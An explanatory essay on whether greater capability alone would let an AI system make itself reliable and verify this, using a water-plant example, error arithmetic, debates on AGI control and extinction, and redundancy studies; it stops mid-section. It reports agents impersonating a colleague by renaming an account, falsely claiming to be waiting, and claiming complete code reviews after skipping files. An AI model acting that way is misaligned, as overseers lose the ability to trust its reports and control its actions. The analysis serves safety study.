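# Whether greater capability alone would let an AI system solve its own reliability and verification problems

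## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Some people claim that an AI system far more capable than any human engineer could make itself reliable, and confirm that it had done so, without people first solving those problems for it. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply, adjusting pumps, valves and chlorine doses once a minute for five years. The system would make about 2.6 million decisions, and a single bad one could poison people. Suppose it may also rewrite its own code, so that by the fifth year the plant runs on software that no person wrote. People who accept the claim expect a capable enough system to manage this, much as a good engineer manages what a novice cannot. Critics reply that these people have assumed this and that nobody has argued for it.

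The argument turns on four words: capability, reliability, specification and verification.

### Capability and reliability

*Capability* here means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Researchers usually measure it by the system's success rate on a set of such tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. Some philosophers use a stricter definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a machine learning system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On that account the claim is partly true by definition, since a system would not count as capable of running a waterworks unless it would run one reliably. But a higher benchmark score would not show that the next,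 more powerful model is capable in this stricter sense, so it is clearer to keep capability and reliability separate.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does what its users require, across repeated attempts, varied conditions and time. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk guidance, adopts an international standard's wording and defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval and the conditions both matter at the waterworks, where a system that copes with a dry week may not cope with five years that include floods. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the word has no meaning until someone has decided what counts as a failure, what conditions the system is to work under, and what evidence supports the judgement.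 At the waterworks, someone would have to decide whether a ten-minute drop in pressure counts as a failure.

A system can be very capable and still unreliable. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Such an agent may know the fare rules better than any clerk, but passengers still cannot rely on it. A pocket calculator, by contrast, can do very little but does it reliably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures, and for this reason treats all four as independent of raw capability.

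Giving a model the same task several times can measure the difference between capability and reliability. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks that involve calls to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each model tried every task five times. A lenient count, which requires at least one attempt to succeed, is close to what people mean by capability, and all 19 models score between 85% and 92% on it. A strict count, which requires all five to succeed, is close to what people mean by reliability. Strict scores range from 42% to 86%, a spread far wider than chance would produce. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest lenient score but was only middling in consistency. The strict count is the relevant one for an agent that sends payments or doses water, because nobody can discard its failed attempts and keep a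 successful one.

### Specification and verification

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must and must never do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives it four parts: the desired outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the system is allowed to take, and its budget.

An incident they retell shows why a specification must cover more than the outcome. In a simulated software company, an agent had to get the address of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who had specified only the goal would record that the agent never got the repository. The renaming, which the agent never reversed,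 counts as a violation only if the specification also covers what the agent may change.

*Verification* means establishing, by proof, testing or inspection, that a system meets a stated requirement. It is only as good as that requirement. If the city's specification limits chlorine but omits lead, a system can pass every check and still deliver bad water. Engineers use a separate term, *validation*, for confirming that a system meets the needs of its intended use, and the definition NIST adopts calls for "objective evidence" of this.

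### What small error rates add up to

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the whole task, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n. For 100 steps at 99% each, that probability is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If each step becomes ten times less likely to fail but the task becomes ten times longer, the probability hardly changes, since 0.999^1000 is also about 0.37.

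Let ε be the chance that a step fails. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the inequality (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN) for a task of N steps. When ε is small and εN is modest, the two sides are nearly equal, so the chance of success depends mainly on εN, the expected number of failures. In both examples εN equals 1, which gives a chance of success of about e^(−1), or 0.37. Making a task ten times longer therefore cancels a tenfold reduction in the failure rate per step.

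For the waterworks, with its 2.6 million decisions, the same formula gives these figures:

| Chance of a serious error per decision | Chance of five years without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 260 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 77% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% |

In this calculation, a success rate of 99.999% is far too low, though it would be excellent on almost any benchmark. The same arithmetic applies to rewrites of the code, which is why the 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* looked to something like mathematical proof. If the axioms are true, the steps of a proof do not each add a separate chance of failure.

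The independence assumption is the doubtful one. Real systems notice and repair some of their mistakes, which the formula leaves out. Wang and colleagues show how much repair matters with a hypothetical system that has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. Once it has gone wrong, each further step carries a 5% chance of irreversible failure. Without repair, the system survives 100 steps about one time in ten. With a 25% chance per step of clearing an existing error, it survives about six times in ten.

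Steps also influence one another, which can raise or lower the chance of completing a whole chain. Wan and colleagues multiplied models' success rates on separate subtasks to predict that the models would complete 41% of chains of 20 linked subtasks, but they completed 74%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps that result depends on. The rest probably arises because a model that handles the early part of a given simulated service tends to handle the later part too, so its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Errors can also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite repeated runs of tool-using agents in which one call off the usual path was associated with a rise of 22.7 percentage points in the chance that the next call would also stray.

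In the extreme case of bunching, p^n no longer applies. If the only danger at the waterworks is a design flaw that the system has a 1% chance of containing, and that is certain to cause ruin if present, then the chance of five clean years is 99%, however many decisions the system takes. That is far better than most of the figures in the table, but every copy of a flawed system carries the flaw, and the system's own checks may carry it too.

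The failure rate also need not stay constant through a task. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that AI agents fail at a steady rate per minute of the time a human would need, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He abandoned this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new statistical analysis found falling rates in every model it covered. Falling rates mean that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a steady rate implies. Estimates for high success rates remain very uncertain, since two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty in the length of task they predict agents can complete with 99% success.

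The table shows the scale of the problem, but it is not a forecast. The city needs the rate of serious errors that are not caught in time to be very low, and success on short tasks is poor evidence about that rate.

### Three versions of the claim

Someone who believes that an AI system could solve its own reliability and verification problems may mean only that some sufficiently capable system could do it. This is the *possibility claim*. One working example would prove it, but refuting it would require showing that no system could succeed. Even a long record of failures would not be enough, because a defender could always argue that a more capable future system might succeed.

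The *trend claim* is that systems become more reliable and easier to verify as they become more capable, without separate effort. Researchers can test this by measuring successive generations of models. The trend claim may well be false even if the possibility claim is true, because the next ten systems might all fail to solve their own reliability and verification problems before some distant system does.

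The *timing claim* is that the solution arrives before unreliability does serious harm. A city deciding this year what to connect to its pumps needs this claim to hold, and even a steady upward trend would not guarantee that. Ord's original model, which illustrates why, combined the constant failure rate with an observed trend in which the length of task that agents complete half the time doubled every seven months. On those assumptions, agents reach 99% success at any given length about four years after they reach 50%, and 99.9% about six years after. Ord has since dropped the constant rate, so these figures are only illustrative, but some delay is hard to avoid. During that delay, people have systems that are good enough to use but not to leave unattended. The researchers at Princeton University think that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably need success rates of 99.9%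 to 99.999%.

It is easy to defend the possibility claim and then to plan as if one had defended the timing claim.

### What "alone" excludes

Every version of the claim is about what greater capability would do alone, which excludes several kinds of help. The clearest example is deliberate reliability engineering. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports the kind of flawless run the waterworks needs, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. The success came from MAKER, a system the researchers designed around the models for long chains of steps, rather than from more capable models. Fairly small models had error rates per step comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models.

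A defender can reply that a capable enough AI would build its own MAKER. That seems fair, so "alone" should exclude the engineering that other people do for the system but allow the engineering it does for itself. The remaining dispute is whether the system would still need things that capability does not provide. It might need an outside checker, because a fault in its reasoning could also spoil its review of that reasoning. It would need new data, since it could not work out by thought how far a buried water main has corroded if nobody has inspected it. It would also need a motive, since a system able to find a flaw in itself may have no reason to repair it. Abram Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that good properties at the outset are not enough if the system later has a motive to modify or remove its safeguards.

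### Convincing oneself and convincing others

Suppose the waterworks system does all of this and concludes that it is safe. It may be right, but the city council has only a report from the system whose reliability is in doubt. Wang and colleagues define dependability as service that people can *justifiably* trust, and good performance alone does not justify that trust. They cite a test in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the skipped files.

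The council needs evidence it can rely on without trusting the source. A formal proof can provide that if a small, well-understood program confirms every step. So can tests chosen and run by someone other than the source. A system might have excellent reasons for confidence in itself that no person could follow. It might also write a persuasive safety case for a design that will fail, and greater capability could plausibly make it better at that too.

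The claim raises two questions. The first is whether greater capability, with no other help, would lead an AI system to run the waterworks for five years without a serious error. The second is whether the people who drink the water would have good reason to believe this before they gave the system control.

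## Why greater capability is expected to suffice, and the objection that this is only asserted

People usually state the claim in a sentence or two, in the middle of an argument about something else, so a reader has to reconstruct the premises. A fair version has three:

1. The obstacles that stop engineers from building reliable, verified systems are problems of search, design and attention.
2. Greater capability raises a system's success on problems of search, design and attention.
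3. No obstacle lies beyond every possible system.

If all this is true, the argument runs, then some sufficiently capable system could overcome every obstacle, including those in its own workings.

At the waterworks, search means finding one dosing program that behaves well among billions of possible ones. Design means arranging the software so that a fault in the billing records cannot reach the chlorine valves. Attention means reading the last of a million lines of code as carefully as the first, which people do badly and a computer might do well. To find out whether all the obstacles are of these kinds, someone would have to collect a large number of engineering failures and ask what would have prevented each one. A sharper reviewer would have prevented some, but others happened because nobody had taken a measurement or written down a requirement.

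In a 2024 critique of plans to make AI safe by mathematical proof, Andrew Dickson cites a partial inventory of this sort, an analysis of failed Mars probes that attributes about 20% of the total risk of failure to programming and software. Flawless programming would have left the other 80%. This suggests that software is the smaller part of the problem, though it doesn't limit what greater capability could do, since a better designer might also have built a better heat shield.

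The premise that capability raises success is close to true by definition, since researchers measure capability by success rates. The important question is how high those rates go. An AI that finds 99% of a program's bugs is far more capable than one that finds 90%, but if the program has 1,000 serious bugs, the better AI still misses ten. The rates that matter to a defender are those on reliability work itself, counted strictly over repeated attempts, and for something like the waterworks they need to be extremely high.

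The premise that every obstacle can be overcome by some system also doesn't imply that some system can overcome all of its own obstacles. A more capable system is usually larger and more intricate, which makes it harder to verify. Let V(c) be the complexity of the most complex system that an AI of capability c can verify, and S(c) the complexity of that AI itself. The claim holds only if V(c) ≥ S(c) at some level c. If V keeps rising but always stays slightly below S, every AI can verify its predecessors but not itself.

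A defender could answer that a capable AI could build and verify a simple controller for the waterworks, then let it run the pumps, instead of verifying itself. This seems right for jobs that a simple controller can do. It doesn't help when a job needs the AI's full ability, as rewriting its own code may.

### Yudkowsky's chip example

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a founding researcher of the AI safety field, gave an early and careful statement of the idea in a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was answering people who thought a friendly AI was impossible because any powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove the constraints its makers had put there. Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's goals is no reason to do so. He said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not currently want people to die.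 The remaining danger was that an AI would make a mistake while trying to improve itself.

Yudkowsky used chip design as an analogy. Nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so engineers prove beforehand that the design is correct. A person reading a ten-billion-step proof will miss an error somewhere, and the theorem-proving programs of the time could not produce such a proof alone because the number of possible steps exploded as the proof grew. So an engineer chose each intermediate result to aim for, a complicated program searched for a formal proof of it, and a simple program checked the steps. Yudkowsky suggested that a "true AI" might both invent large designs as people do and check each step with extreme reliability, which might let it keep its goals stable through a long series of changes to itself.

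He hedged this claim with "perhaps" and "might", and said that the chapter would not explore the idea in detail. It is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, and the chip example supports it. The human contribution to those proofs was skill in choosing intermediate results. That is a matter of search and design, and it looks like something a machine could do.

The example supports less than it may seem to, though. The chip proofs were trustworthy because a simple checker with hardly any capability had verified them. A more capable prover would have found more proofs, but engineers would still have relied on the checker to trust them. The proofs also showed only that a chip matched a description that people had written.

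In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message of January 2005, Yudkowsky split the construction of a friendly AI into four problems. Designers would need a class of conditions that a self-improving system could provably keep to, a system that proves it keeps to one of them, and a sound way to translate a human intention into such a condition. They would also have to intend something good. The chip example bears mainly on building a system that can prove things about itself. A very capable AI might also help with the translation, but chip verification is no evidence that it would.

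His blog post *What I Think, If Not Why* gives a much less detailed version. In it, he described what he expected if researchers with shallow insight built a self-improving AI. The AI would change itself haphazardly for a while, and its values might drift, until it became "smart enough to do guaranteed self-improvement" and its values froze permanently. In this account, the AI gains the ability to verify as it becomes more intelligent, but the passage doesn't explain how.

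The waterworks system could still fail the city. Suppose that during the haphazard period it began to aim for good readings on its chlorine sensors instead of safe water. Once it could guarantee its own stability, it would preserve that error. Yudkowsky preferred an AI whose builders had strong guarantees from the start that would hold through a billion successive modifications. He evidently thought that an AI could become capable enough to verify itself, but too late to help.

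The 2008 chapter also warns against inferring that an AI would do something from the fact that it could, as defenders of the claim often do. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that this doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the superintelligence would also have to want to bake them. Similarly, even if a capable AI could verify itself, it would also have to want to.

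### Who has to prove what

In his 2023 post *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen argues that no method could keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do broadly what people can, safe for humans over the long term. He credits his technical arguments to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. The two sides rarely debate each other directly, but they do in the comments on this post.

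Tamsin Leake, who works on designs for aligned AI (AI whose goals match what its makers intend), disagreed. Leake holds that a sufficiently intelligent AI, once aligned well enough, would recognise disastrous outcomes as undesirable and try to prevent them, by shutting itself down if necessary. Leake also holds that at some level of intelligence such an AI would be able to prevent them, and that people can build an AI that is both willing and able to do so before it causes large-scale, irreversible damage.

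Leake then sketched a way to do this, in which the first AI would take a single action, probably launching a second AI that it had designed with great care. It would give this successor enough error-correcting codes (spare data that lets a computer detect and repair corrupted bits) for its copies to be "corrupted approximately 0 times until heat death", when the universe runs out of usable energy. The first AI could do all this with limited information about the world and without interacting with it.

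Ellen answered that Leake could equally insist that a number can be divided by zero, and that insisting would not make his reasoning any sounder. "The burden of proof is on you," he wrote. He added that Leake was crediting error correction with a "magical quality" that it lacks. Whether this technical complaint is right depends on how redundancy works.

Ellen has a point about the logic of the exchange. The possibility claim is simply the belief that an intelligent enough AI would be able to prevent the bad outcomes, and the timing claim is the belief that people can build one before it does irreversible damage. Leake lists both beliefs and derives neither, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt them too. It was fair to offer them in a forum comment as the core of a disagreement. But the sketch of the two AIs does not supply the missing argument, because it assumes that the first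 AI is reliable enough to get its one action right.

Designing without interaction also passes a difficulty on to the system being designed. An AI that designed the waterworks controller from old plans, without ever seeing the pipes, would have to build a controller that could detect their condition later. That controller would need sensors, feedback and room for error, which is roughly what Ellen says any such system would need.

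It is less clear that the burden of proof falls where Ellen puts it. Ellen's reason is that a mistake about this machinery could kill every living species. Setting the burden of proof by the stakes is a good rule for deciding whether to build something, and the city council should probably adopt it before connecting an AI to the pumps, but it isn't evidence for or against the possibility claim.

An argument in Yudkowsky's chapter puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls something impossible, because that claim covers every approach that anyone will ever think of. People once made such a claim about flying machines. By this standard Ellen has far more to prove than Leake, because Ellen's conclusion covers every method of control.

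The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy leans towards Ellen's side, and Ellen quotes his remark from 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI is solvable. Yampolskiy's article *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious about what this implies. It says the problem could be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partly solvable, and that researchers do not know which "with any degree of confidence". That seems the right conclusion to draw from a missing proof, and it means that both Leake and Ellen still need to argue for their positions.

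### Ellen's own claim under the same test

Ellen's conclusion, according to *The Control Problem*, is that AGI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". The reasoning starts from the premise that a system can detect and correct only a small part of its components' effects on the world. Some uncorrected effects will happen to help those components survive and multiply. Over time these effects accumulate, as favourable mutations do in evolution, and push the planet towards conditions that suit hardware and kill people.

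One commenter could not see why it would be impossible for an intelligent system to model and manage its surroundings. In this commenter's view, success depends on how able the system is and what kind of world it faces. It should be easy to build toy worlds in which Ellen's statements are false, such as a world with ten possible states and a controller that can see and set all ten. So Ellen needs some fact about the real world that makes the task hopeless for every possible mind.

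Ellen replied that the share of its own effects that a system can control falls as the system gains components. She has a point, because if any group of parts might interact, 10 parts have about 1,000 possible groupings and 20 have about a million, which would leave V(c) further and further behind S(c). But engineers spend much of their effort preventing most of these possible interactions. Isolating the billing software from the chlorine valves, for example, prevents many at once. Ellen would have to show that the interactions nobody can prevent still grow faster than a system's ability to manage them.

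Ellen reported that another reader found the claim that evolution would overwhelm control "more asserted than proven". He gave a longer explanation, then wrote that anyone who disagreed would first need to show that the evolutionary pressures are simple enough for the machinery to model. He was asking his critics to disprove a premise he had not established, which is what he had objected to Leake doing.

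The post acknowledges that it omits formal reasoning for brevity. It reports Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years and lists reasons for the speed, such as hardware's fast reproduction, but gives no calculation. In a later post, *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen dismisses as a nitpick the reply that nobody can be completely certain of impossibility. He is right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to gamble with humanity, but his conclusion there depends on someone deriving a "control inequality" that no system can satisfy.

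Greater general ability evidently does not bring with it the ability to inspect oneself, as one of Ellen's examples illustrates. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, gets into a rat's brain and removes the rat's fear of the smell of cats, so a cat eats the rat and the parasite moves to its next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but does not notice. The parasite also lives in about 30% of people, few of whom know it.

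But defenders of the view that greater capability is enough can also use this case. People discovered the parasite with microscopes and experiments that no rat could have devised. Their capability made the discovery possible, though someone still had to look, using instruments outside the infected brain.

A defender also doesn't need to show perfect reliability. The commenter who called success contingent suggested that superhuman robustness might make failures too rare to expect even over geological time. If someone could show that failure rates would fall that low, Ellen's argument would matter little to a city planning for five years, or even over the decades to centuries he gives as the relevant period. So far the commenter has offered this only as a "maybe".

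### More experts, or something better than experts

Dickson makes a more practical argument in his critique of a proposal by the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. They proposed protecting people from dangerous AI with systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety, and they expected AI to do much of the proving. Dickson accepts that AI will probably get better at finding proofs, but he argues that modelling the physical world and specifying what counts as harm are harder. In 2024, he saw little evidence that AI would soon transform either task.

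His fourth challenge to the proposal is that AGI, commonly defined as a system with expert human ability at any task, would amount to more experts. Experts have put something like millions of hours into modelling and specification over several decades, and the problems remain far from solved. So it is "not at all obvious" that even several orders of magnitude more expert labour would bring a breakthrough in the near term. If a breakthrough needs superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond any expert, it will come too late for dangers that arise before then.

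Dickson's estimate of the hours looks low. Ten thousand researchers working full-time put in about 20 million hours a year, and he counts basic physics and the modelling of biology among the efforts. A higher figure helps his case, since it means that more work has failed. But AI can supply hours faster than any profession can. A hundred thousand copies of an expert-level system, working day and night at human speed, would do 2.4 million hours of work a day, or nearly 900 million a year. Dickson grants that this would be an enormous amount of work, but he doubts that the earlier efforts failed for lack of hours.

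Faster thinking does not shorten physical waiting. Suppose the city wants a model of how its water mains decay, and human experts would need ten years to produce it, eight for analysis and two for waiting while test pipes corrode. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the analysis in about a month, but the project would still take just over two years, making it only about five times faster overall. More copies of the AI could run many tests side by side, but they would not shorten the wait either.

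That limits speed, which partly supports Dickson, but a fivefold gain is still substantial. A field that needed fifty more years of such work might need about ten. His argument is strongest for problems where most of the time is spent on physical processes rather than on thought. He does not say how the time divides for the problems he has in mind, and the split surely differs between studying corroding pipes and wording a safety requirement.

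Superhuman skill is a harder case for his argument, because an AI that had it might remove the wait itself, for instance by finding a measurement that reveals decay in an afternoon. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that people underrate this prospect because they picture intelligence as ranging from a dull person to Einstein. He thought that range was a small dot on the scale from an amoeba to a human. Humans defeated lions without growing better claws, and no number of mice would have reached the Moon. If AI improves along that longer scale, we can't infer much about what it could do by counting hours of expert work.

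This argument answers the definition of AGI as "more experts", but it does not show that the new ability would include reliability. The comparison between humans and mice is only one case, and it fits the argument poorly. Humans are far more intelligent than mice and can send probes to Mars, yet by Dickson's account about half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson, in turn, assumes that AI will stay at expert level long enough for serious harm to occur before anything better arrives, but he does not estimate how long that would be.

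Omohundro replied to Dickson in 2024. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, partly because he thought the technology was about to change. He reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" for safety work. The forecast has held up, since AI systems have now proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

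This strongly supports the premise that greater capability makes search more successful. Comparable progress on physical models and specifications would count against Dickson, but this does not settle the argument with him, because he had already accepted that proving would improve. Besides making a forecast about models and specifications, Omohundro argued that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start, and that many disciplines already have precise models that researchers are now translating into the proof language Lean. Another commenter complained that Dickson had made the task too big, since showing that a DNA-printing machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body.

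Both replies narrow the problem, which may be the most useful thing to do with it. The city could ask for a proof that the controller never opens a chlorine valve beyond a set point, rather than a proof that no one will ever fall ill. But people would be choosing that narrower question and relying on it to be the right one. Anyone who argues that capability alone is enough has to expect the AI to make that choice well.

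### Are the "impossible" problems that fell a fair sample?

Much of the confidence that greater capability will suffice comes from a historical pattern in which experts called something impossible and someone later did it. Recently, in mathematics, an AI has often been the one to do it. This pattern makes it tempting to expect that AI will solve its own reliability problems too.

Ellen gives examples of the opposite pattern. Inventors worked for centuries on perpetual motion machines, which no amount of talent could have made possible. The mathematician David Hilbert spent thirty years on a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics, and declared "We will know!" when Kurt Gödel had already found the theorem that ruled it out in the form Hilbert wanted. Ellen acknowledges that history supports either outcome, and that safe AGI could turn out to be like the flying machine. Deciding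 which list reliability belongs on would require knowing what it has in common with the items on each.

The mathematical problems that AI has solved were stated exactly, and a machine could confirm the answers. Some of the work at the waterworks is like this, such as proving that a dosing program never exceeds its limit. Finding out which pipes have corroded is not, and neither is deciding whether a ten-minute drop in pressure counts as a failure.

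Suppose, for illustration, that the city faces ten independent obstacles and must overcome them all. Seven are exact problems that a capable AI is certain to solve. The other three need measurement or judgement, and the AI has a 50% chance of solving each, so the chance of overcoming all ten is one in eight. Making the AI better at exact problems would not change that figure.

The sample is also biased toward successes. When an AI system solves an old problem, the news spreads widely, but hardly anyone records the problems that systems tried and failed to solve. Without that record, nobody can work out a success rate, even for mathematics. For a fairer test, engineers would first list the obstacles that have defeated them in running plants like the waterworks, with poor measurements and vague requirements appearing as often as they do in practice. Successive AI systems would then attempt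 the whole list, and people who had no part in building those systems would judge the results.

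## Redundancy and error correction

Leake expected error-correcting codes to keep copies of an AI intact until the heat death of the universe, and Ellen replied that codes can't do this. Leake was right about copying, but keeping copies intact is a small part of keeping a system reliable. Redundancy also works this well only when faults are independent.

### How unreliable parts make a reliable whole

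Suppose the waterworks runs three copies of its dosing program on separate computers and applies whatever setting at least two of them agree on. Each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and the copies fail independently. In the worst case, where wrong copies always agree with each other, the majority is wrong whenever two or three copies are. With p = 0.01, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003,

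or about 0.03%. Three times the hardware has made failures more than thirty times rarer, and five copies bring the figure down to about 0.001%. This depends on each copy usually being right. If p were above one half, extra copies would make the majority worse.

Error-correcting codes protect data with fewer extra bits than storing everything three times. In the code that Richard Hamming devised around 1950, three check bits accompany every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether the number of ones in a different group of three data bits is odd or even. If any one of the seven bits flips, the computer can identify it from the pattern of failed checks and flip it back. If two flip at once, the pattern points to the wrong bit, and the computer flips a correct one. Longer blocks need proportionately fewer check bits, and seven are enough to protect 64 bits of data against a single flip.

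Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman on whether AI could preserve goals and institutions for millions of years, relies on the noisy-channel theorem. For long enough messages, a suitable code makes the chance of error as small as desired while lengthening the message only by a constant factor. The theorem doesn't provide a way to build such a code, but the best modern codes come close to the theoretical limit on efficiency.

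Even plain copying can preserve data for a very long time if a computer keeps repairing the copies. Suppose memory flips one bit in 100 billion each day. A computer holds five copies of a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) and resets every bit to the majority value once a day. Over a billion years, the chance that even one bit of the data ends up wrong is about 1 in 30,000. Two more copies would make errors about 30 billion times rarer. Leake's claim is therefore reasonable for storage, provided that someone keeps replacing the hardware.

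Computation is harder to protect than storage, because one step's mistake becomes the next step's input. Gács (1986) points out that information held anywhere during a computation decays and needs active maintenance. John von Neumann (1952) had described a way to provide that maintenance in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His method performs each small part of a calculation several times on different components, takes a vote, and passes the result to the next part. The components that count the votes can fail too, so he used many of them side by side and carried each signal on a bundle of wires. A faulty voter then spoils one wire in the bundle, and the next round of voting corrects it. The method requires fairly reliable components to begin with. It also can't make a single device that acts on the final result, such as a chlorine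 valve, more reliable.

Redundancy adds only modest overhead. A computation with w operations needs a failure rate of roughly 1/w per operation, and each extra copy of an operation divides its failure rate by a roughly constant factor. The number of copies therefore grows with log w, and the whole computation takes about w log w operations instead of w. Going from a million operations to a billion requires only about one and a half times as many copies of each. Forethought notes that this works only if the computer uses discrete values, such as ones and zeros, and the errors are largely independent. Almost all AI systems meet the first condition. The second is a fair assumption for stray bit flips, but no code can recover data from a computer that a meteor has destroyed, so the report recommends keeping copies in many places to protect against disasters of that size.

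### Faults that copies share

Suppose the three dosing programs also share a flaw that makes them all wrong on the same 0.1% of decisions. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If c is the chance of a common-cause failure and m is the chance of a wrong majority from independent faults, the overall chance of failure is c + (1 − c)m, which is never less than c.

| Copies | Wrong majority, independent faults only | With a shared fault of 0.1% |
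|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Adding a fifth copy of the hardware, or any more after that, would improve reliability by almost nothing. Over five years, the fault the copies share would by itself produce about 2,600 bad doses, and the copies would vote unanimously for each one.

Identical copies of a program share its bugs. An older idea, called N-version programming, was to have separate teams write the program from the same specification and take a vote among the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then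 ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the versions' failures had been independent, two or more should have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of all the faults turned up in two or more programs, including programs from different universities, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from a defect in the specification. They added that they had studied only one application, and that N-version programming might still be worth using.

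In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

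Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible trios. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, and much of the gain comes from outvoting it. The worst trios still failed 419 times, evidently because a majority of their members had made the same mistake. Defenders of greater capability can point out that none of the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex agent got into the test failed even once, so they had no failures in common. However, the test covered only one small problem, and its specification has been public for forty years.

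In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five AI-written programs on a broader set of 224 programming problems. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

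### Do better models share fewer errors?

The evidence so far suggests that the errors of more capable models are less independent, which does not support the trend claim. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for a shared developer. The questions may partly explain this, because an accurate model misses mainly the hard or misleading ones, where a single wrong answer may look especially plausible.

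A standard formula shows what such correlation costs. If k voters have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and measured φ at 0.39. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and on the same formula no panel of such models, however large, could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The task is a soft one on which people often disagree as well, so these figures may not carry over to exact work.

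Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for the same floor in mathematics. If β is the fraction of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong, then no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a well-known set of competition problems. This estimate rests on only 17 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of models do not determine β, so an engineer can't find the floor by comparing models two at a time.

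For two models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it simplifies to

p² + ρp(1 − p).

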